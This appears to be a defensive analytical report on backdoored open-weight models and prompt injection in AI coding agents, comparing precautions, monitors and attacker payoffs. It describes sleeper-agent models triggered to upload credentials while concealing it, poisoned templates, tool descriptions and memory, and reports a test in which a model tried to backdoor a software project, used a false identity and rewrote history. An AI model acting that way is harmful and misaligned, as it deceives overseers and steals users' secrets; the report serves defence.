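The version of the treatment that taught the model simply to carry on with the user's task also lowered its success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points, and the untouched model's rate was only 50 to 69 per cent. Defenders can't tell whether the treatment has worked without the trigger. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in the intermediate layers of one treated model, although the harmful action had stopped. They did not test whether further training could bring the action back.

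### What each precaution closes

Most precautions act on something other than the weights, so they help with some of the four routes much more than others:

| Precaution | Code that runs on loading | Altered template | Stolen or borrowed identity | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe file formats | Closed in the weights file, open in Python files and flawed software | Open | Open | Open |
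| Fixed file hashes | Stops later changes | Stops later changes | Stops later replacements | Stops later changes |
| Signatures | Stops changes by outsiders | Stops changes by outsiders | Closed, unless the thief can also sign | Stops changes by outsiders |
| Official sources | Avoids strangers' uploads | Avoids strangers' uploads | Avoids imitators, not stolen accounts | Avoids strangers' uploads |
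| Narrow permissions | Little help unless the loading program is isolated too | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Logging | Speeds up discovery | Speeds up discovery | Speeds up discovery | Helps an investigation |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single number in the file changes the hash. A user who records the hash of a tested version and refuses any other is safe from an attacker who later replaces the model or registers the publisher's abandoned name. The user also has to record hashes for the template, configuration and any Python files. A hash offers no protection if the recorded version was already bad.

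A signature proves whose key signed a model, but nothing about how the model behaves. If an insider swaps the weights before release, the signature will still be valid. The Miasma worm's packages also carried valid signatures, so signing doesn't fully protect against stolen credentials either. Publishers can reduce that risk by keeping the signing key where someone with the upload token can't access it.

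Hashes and signatures are most useful to people who run official releases and least useful to users near the top of the ranking. An anonymous uploader can provide both, but they would prove only that the file came from that uploader. A volunteer's quantized copy won't match the developer's hash even if the volunteer was honest. Switching to the developer's own copy, where one exists, protects those users more than any check on the copy they have.

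Narrow permissions reduce *d* even if every other precaution has failed. A model that drafts replies for a person to send can do less than one that issues refunds. But restricting the model doesn't stop a malicious program that runs while the model is loading, because that program doesn't act through the model. The loading software needs its own restrictions, such as running on an isolated machine that stores no passwords. Agents need further controls. The blog post on Codex points out that even an agent with strictly limited commands can do harm through permitted actions, such as writing a subtly wrong patch that passes its tests.

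An investigator can trace a harmful output to a particular file only if logs record the model's hash along with the output, though logging doesn't prevent such outputs. According to the same post, as of August 2026 Codex had no built-in way to check a local model against a known hash or to record which checkpoint produced each session, so users had to write their own scripts.

### The risk that only weight-level measures reduce

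Suppose a firm takes all of these precautions. It can still end up with a harmful backdoor under three conditions:

- The checkpoint is the genuine one, or it has an accepted reason to differ from the original.
- The harmful output is something the model has permission to produce.
- The output looks ordinary enough to pass whatever checks the firm makes.

A coding model that leaves out a login check for selected customers would meet all three. So would a model that gives slightly slanted advice, if nobody compares its answers with another model's. To reduce the remaining risk, the firm would have to examine or change the weights. It could compare them with a clean copy if one exists, run a scanner such as Microsoft's, or try a removal method like Huang and colleagues'.

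Even here, ordinary precautions may be the better choice. The factors in the formula multiply, so a code review that catches seven out of eight flaws reduces exposure as much as a treatment that removes seven out of eight backdoors. The review also catches honest mistakes, which happen every day. The treatment protects only against tampering, which nobody has yet confirmed in real use, and it makes the model a little worse at everything else. Weight-level measures make more sense for firms that already review carefully and for output that people can't judge well by reading.

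Detectors that scan for tampered weights may also make more sense for a hub than for most of its users. Scanning every model would produce too many false alarms, but a hub could scan only the 44,000 or so models, 1.5 per cent of the total, that account for nearly all downloads. A detector with the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured would wrongly flag about 4,300 of them. Reviewing those would be a lot of work, and the detector might do worse on models it wasn't built for, but a company that wants to protect most downloads could manage it. The hub would have to scan quickly, because interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face.

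Official guidance mostly puts ordinary precautions first. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on AI recommends using safe file formats, scanning model files and designing systems to treat the model as an untrusted component. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a 2025 list for applications built on language models. It ranks prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, first, supply chain problems third, and data and model poisoning fourth. For the supply chain, OWASP recommends verifiable sources, signatures and file hashes. The ranking reflects expert judgement more than incident counts, so it isn't independent evidence of how common each attack is. Both sets of advice are still sensible for most users, because existing precautions cover the attacks that criminals have carried out.

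The House committees focus more on where a model comes from. According to Bot Mutiny, they recommend a standard for recording models' origins and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot's base model from such a list, but not whether the weights contained anything hidden.

The committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. This would reduce *p* for sabotage by a Chinese developer if officials can identify Chinese weights inside products with American names, but it would not address tampered copies of American models. The committees' proposal to evaluate Chinese models systematically comes closest to a weight-level measure. The same tests would be worth running on the most popular quantized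 copies and adapters, whichever country the original model came from.

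## How agent autonomy changes the comparison

So far, the comparison has mostly treated altered weights as changing what a model writes. When the model runs as an agent, some of what it writes becomes action, so a tampered checkpoint can do much of what a hidden program does. Weight-level tampering is therefore considerably more dangerous in agents than in chat models. It isn't clearly more serious than the other threats, though, because agent autonomy also makes altered templates, add-ons and planted text more dangerous.

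### From a line of text to an action

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to undo the last change to a project. The model can't change the project directly, so it outputs a short piece of text that names a tool and a command in an agreed format. The harness parses this request and checks it against the user's settings, which may allow the command, block it or require the user's approval. If the command runs, the harness passes the result back to the model as text, and the model either requests another action or writes a summary for the user.

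Suppose someone has tampered with the model so that it also outputs a command to upload the user's passwords. In a chat window, the command appears on the screen and does nothing unless the user copies and runs it, as Mir2k's victims had to do. In an agent with the same weights, the harness can run the command within a second, and the user may see only the summary. The command can reach anything the agent's account can.

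One difference from a hidden program remains. A program that runs on loading never passes through the harness, but every command from a tampered model does, so the attack has to succeed at each step:

P(harm) = P(request) × P(recognised) × P(permitted) × P(works)

Most experiments measure only the first factor. Say that a backdoor produces its request 99.6 per cent of the time, the harness recognises 95 per cent of those requests, the settings permit half, and the command works on 90 per cent of machines. The whole attack then succeeds about 43 per cent of the time. (Only the 99.6 per cent comes from an experiment.)

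Users control the third factor, but many give up that control. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user may review every request at first, then switch to automatic approval after a run of good results and read the agent's summaries instead.

### What the agent experiments cost and achieved

The most complete demonstration is ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, from October 2026. The security company altered a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the agent sent credentials from the project's files to a server the company controlled. In separate tests, the model made the harmful request for all 50 prompts with the trigger and the correct ordinary request for all 50 without it. Computing cost about $8 for this model and less than $50 for the whole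 project.

Even with no false triggers in 50 prompts, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. A busy agent makes hundreds of requests a day, so even a much lower rate could expose the backdoor quickly. ProjectDiscovery points out that an attacker could change what the harmful command does months after release, without retraining the model. That removes one advantage of altered templates over tampered weights.

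Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a smaller demonstration at the company Chaos Labs. The team altered Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and connected it to an unmodified harness called Pi. The trigger was "summarize today's meetings", a plausible office request. The model responded with requests to collect passwords and the session's transcript and send them to a placeholder address. Goldberg gives no success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence that the attack is possible than that it is reliable.

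Two papers from researchers at the company Armada measured reliability more carefully. *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to add a hidden upload of the user's credentials to its ordinary requests whenever the system prompt gave the year as 2026. The model did so 99.6 per cent of the time on average with this trigger, and 0.7 per cent of the time when the year was earlier. The group's September paper repeated the experiment with two sizes of model, using 1,000 test conversations with the trigger and 1,000 without it. Its six altered models requested the upload in at least 99.6 per cent of the triggered conversations and at most 0.6 per cent of the others.

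In September Pallakonda and colleagues also tested whether the altered models would mention the upload in their replies. An unaltered model with the same upload in its conversation mentioned it in over 90 per cent of its replies. At normal settings, the altered models never did, even without training aimed at concealment. However, both papers counted an attack as a success once the model had produced the request. The upload address in the September experiments didn't exist, and the researchers attacked no real system.

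These success rates are much higher than Tanveer's, whose edits produced a complete tool request in only three of ten models. The other researchers trained their models on examples, and a model that can already use tools seems to learn an extra request easily. Direct editing can also work. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Pogorelec explains that an agent altered by this method, called Lazarus, executes an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Minnich and colleagues, also at Microsoft, warn that poisoned training data can have the same result as a poisoned checkpoint, so an honest developer could produce such an agent without knowing it.

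None of these experiments estimates how many such models attackers have released. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*.

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, a study from JFrog, got a tampered model to leak a secret from a restricted test environment, and they name three preconditions that the other thefts share:

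- The harness runs the request without asking anyone.
- The agent can reach a secret worth stealing.
- Some network path out of the machine is open.

The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Other kinds of harm don't require all three, since an agent with no network connection can still delete files or write a flawed patch.

### Why autonomy favours tampering

A backdoor can have many more triggers in an agent than in a chat model. An attacker often has to send a chat model a phrase or wait for an unusual question to set off its backdoor. The text an agent works from also includes the date, available tools, file names and the results of earlier commands, any of which could be a trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the trigger depends on the meaning of the conversation, not on fixed wording. The altered agent retrieves stored information about the user and sends it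 out in what looks like an ordinary search. The attacker's replies to those searches can then steer the agent, so more data leaks as the conversation continues.

Autonomy also strengthens the weakest premise in the argument from experiments, that harm will follow. A false answer does damage only if somebody believes it, and flawed code only if somebody runs it. But with an agent, Zhang and colleagues observe, credentials may be stolen or a payment made "before a human reviewer intervenes".

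A backdoor is easier to discover if its trigger is common. One that depends on the date stays inactive while people test the model, then acts in every session once the date arrives. Users of a popular model could then discover it very quickly, much as they would a hidden program with a timer.

### Other ways to attack an agent

An agent that acts on a tampered model's output will also act on output caused by malicious text. Altered templates have already been used this way outside the laboratory, in the timdedid models, to instruct coding agents to download and run a script.

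Add-ons, such as skills and tool servers, are another source of instructions for an agent. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A tool server is a program that offers the agent extra tools. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that use MCP, a standard for connecting tools to models. Chu describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before deciding what to do. Attackers also publish harmful add-ons under trusted names. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses one that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent and gave the attacker a lasting way to log in to the victim's machine.

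Planted instructions don't require the victim to install anything. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* shows that text hidden in other people's code could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program. Both agents normally use closed models, whose weights an outsider can't alter, so this method reaches many users whom a tampered checkpoint can't. Feedbagel's news roundup *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents* includes a headline that attributes about 4,000 compromised developer machines to an attack that began with an instruction in a GitHub issue's title. A headline is thin evidence for the exact number, but nobody has documented a single victim of a tampered checkpoint.

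Other attacks can also stay dormant. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests planted instructions that remain in an agent's session, memory or skills until a later request sets them off. Chu cites an experiment in which attackers using only ordinary queries got false entries into an agent's memory in 98.2 per cent of attempts. A user can remove such an entry by clearing the memory, but removing a backdoor usually means replacing the model.

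Attackers can also ignore the model and go after the software around it:

- In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building agents, stole cloud and GitHub credentials whenever Python started, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*.
- Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attackers who exploited LiteLLM gateways, which pass requests between programs and models, and went on to collect credentials and mine cryptocurrency.
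- SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy server that an attacker found and offered to other people as a free language model. It received a real coding session, including the contents of files and a list of the agent's tools. A hostile operator could have replied with malicious requests without tampering with any weights.

All the recorded attacks on agents in these sources used code, text or stolen access. Investigators find those more easily than altered weights, so the record may understate weight tampering. But the attacks also show that attackers already have several working ways to exploit agents.

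### Limits that restrain every route

The riskiest agents combine several powers, including access to files, the command line, the network and stored credentials, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*. The article recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, requiring approval for commands and file changes, controlling network connections and keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. It also cites a review of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adapt their planted instructions can get past many published defences, so filtering what the model reads is not enough.

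Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. A scan of the weights won't find a planted document, for example. Limits on permissions avoid this problem because they don't have to detect the attack. An agent that can't access a password can't send it to anyone, whether the attack came through altered weights, a template or a web page.

Monitoring works at the same point in the process. In the version that Pallakonda and colleagues tested in September, a small classifier screens every request, and a language model checks the most suspicious ones against the conversation to see whether the user's task justifies them. Across 10,007 requests, the monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 legitimate requests a day would trigger about five false alarms daily.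 The checks added an average of about half a second to each request.

The monitor caught every malicious request in the test, but all of them were the same upload. An edit that quietly introduces a flaw into a program would be much harder to distinguish from normal work. The same kind of monitor should also catch uploads caused by altered templates or planted instructions, although the test didn't include these. It can't catch a program that runs when the model is loaded, so better monitoring of agents would reduce the threat from tampered weights more than the threat from hidden code.

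Methods that work on the model itself are less dependable. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction, but no single push worked across a whole model family without breaking the model. The September paper also found that, at unusually high randomness, altered models requested the upload in about 2 to 4 per cent of untriggered prompts, while clean models never did. But in March the same group had found the most accidental requests at low randomness, so a defender can't rely on high randomness to reveal altered models.

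Goldberg accepts that strict permissions are better than nothing but argues that companies can't depend on them when the stakes are high, because an attacker needs only one path that the settings leave open. This objection is strongest for agents that need dangerous permissions to do their job. An agent that deploys software, for example, needs credentials and a network connection, so whoever runs it has more reason than most to insist on weights from a known source.

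### The payoff example with more agents

The earlier payoff example assumed that 5 per cent of the copies of a tampered model ran in a setting where altered output could do harm. Agents could raise that share a great deal. OpenClaw, for example, lets people run a downloaded model on their own machine with access to its files and command line. If the share rises to 50 per cent and the other inputs stay the same, 2,400 downloads produce

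2,400 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 540 successes.

| | Malicious code | Altered weights, few agents | Altered weights, many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share run in a vulnerable setting | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Successes from 2,400 downloads | 960 | 54 | 540 |
| Days needed to match code that lasts four days | 4 | 71 | 7 |

If both attacks last equally long, the code still produces more successes, but less than twice as many, compared with almost 18 times as many before. If downloads continue at a steady rate, the altered weights now need to survive for only about a week to overtake code that someone discovers after four days. Each success with altered weights also gives the attacker more than before, since an agent can steal the same passwords that a hidden program would. The attacker's main problem would be staying hidden for that week, because a strange upload attracts more attention than a wrong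 answer.

Fairly small changes to the inputs would make the altered weights produce more successes than the hidden code. If every user eventually meets the trigger, as happens when the trigger is a date, the altered weights produce 1,080 successes. They also produce more than the hidden code if the share of machines that would run that code falls from 50 per cent to below about 28 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these shares, so the example is better evidence that autonomy narrows the gap than that either method produces more successes.

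Altered weights are a more serious threat than altered templates, but the gap between them doesn't grow in the same way. The tenfold increase comes from where people run the model, so it applies to both.

### AI agents as attackers

AI agents can carry out attacks as well as be targeted by them, and they probably reduce the skill needed for weight tampering more than for other methods. Hiding a password stealer in a model repository takes ordinary programming, but altering weights used to require some knowledge of machine learning. In Dabholkar and colleagues' experiment, agents supplied that knowledge. Computing was already cheap, so agents mostly reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

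Distribution is the harder problem for attackers, and agents may help with that too. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Anthropic's model spent 34 hours of a test trying to get a backdoor into an open-source project. When challenged, it used a false identity to support itself and rewrote the project's change history. The xz-utils attacker spent about two years winning a project's trust. If agents could do this kind of work cheaply and in large numbers, every attacker who needs a trusted name would benefit, perhaps most of all those who tamper with weights, because few of their likely victims download from strangers. But the Mythos test involved a backdoor in software, and the ARTEX agent's fake models also relied on malicious code.

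Agents also make defence easier. Microsoft reports that frontier agents can identify the unusual edits in models altered by its method. This could matter more for weights than for code or text, because people and ordinary software could already inspect code and text. Whether tampering gets easier overall depends on how many hubs and companies use agents to check models, and on whether those checks keep up with attackers who test their altered models against them.

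### Signs that the ranking is changing

Several developments would be good reasons to move weight-level tampering up the list:

- **A loss traced to the weights.** Investigators could replay an agent's session with a clean template, without its add-ons or memory, and find that the model still makes the harmful request.
- **A change in criminals' methods.** The people behind campaigns such as timdedid's might start to alter the weights as well, particularly if hubs begin to check templates thoroughly.
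- **Fewer machines that run hidden code.** As old file formats and software disappear, attackers who relied on them will need another method.
- **More agents that run without review.** The important figure is how many people run open-weight models with automatic approval, access to secrets and an open network connection.
- **Copies of research backdoors in strangers' uploads.** Even a clumsy copy would show that criminals had begun to see tampering as practical.

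Monitoring could push the ranking the other way if the makers of popular harnesses turned it on by default.

A hub could look for tampered agents instead of waiting for victims. It could run its most popular uncensored models in an isolated harness that contains fake passwords and record which models try to send them out. In September Pallakonda and colleagues proposed a similar stress test, which would vary the context, the available tools and the randomness, and test more intensively wherever a model's behaviour began to change. Such a test would miss many rare triggers, so a clean result would be only weak reassurance. But even one model that tried to steal the fake passwords could lead investigators to the first confirmed case.
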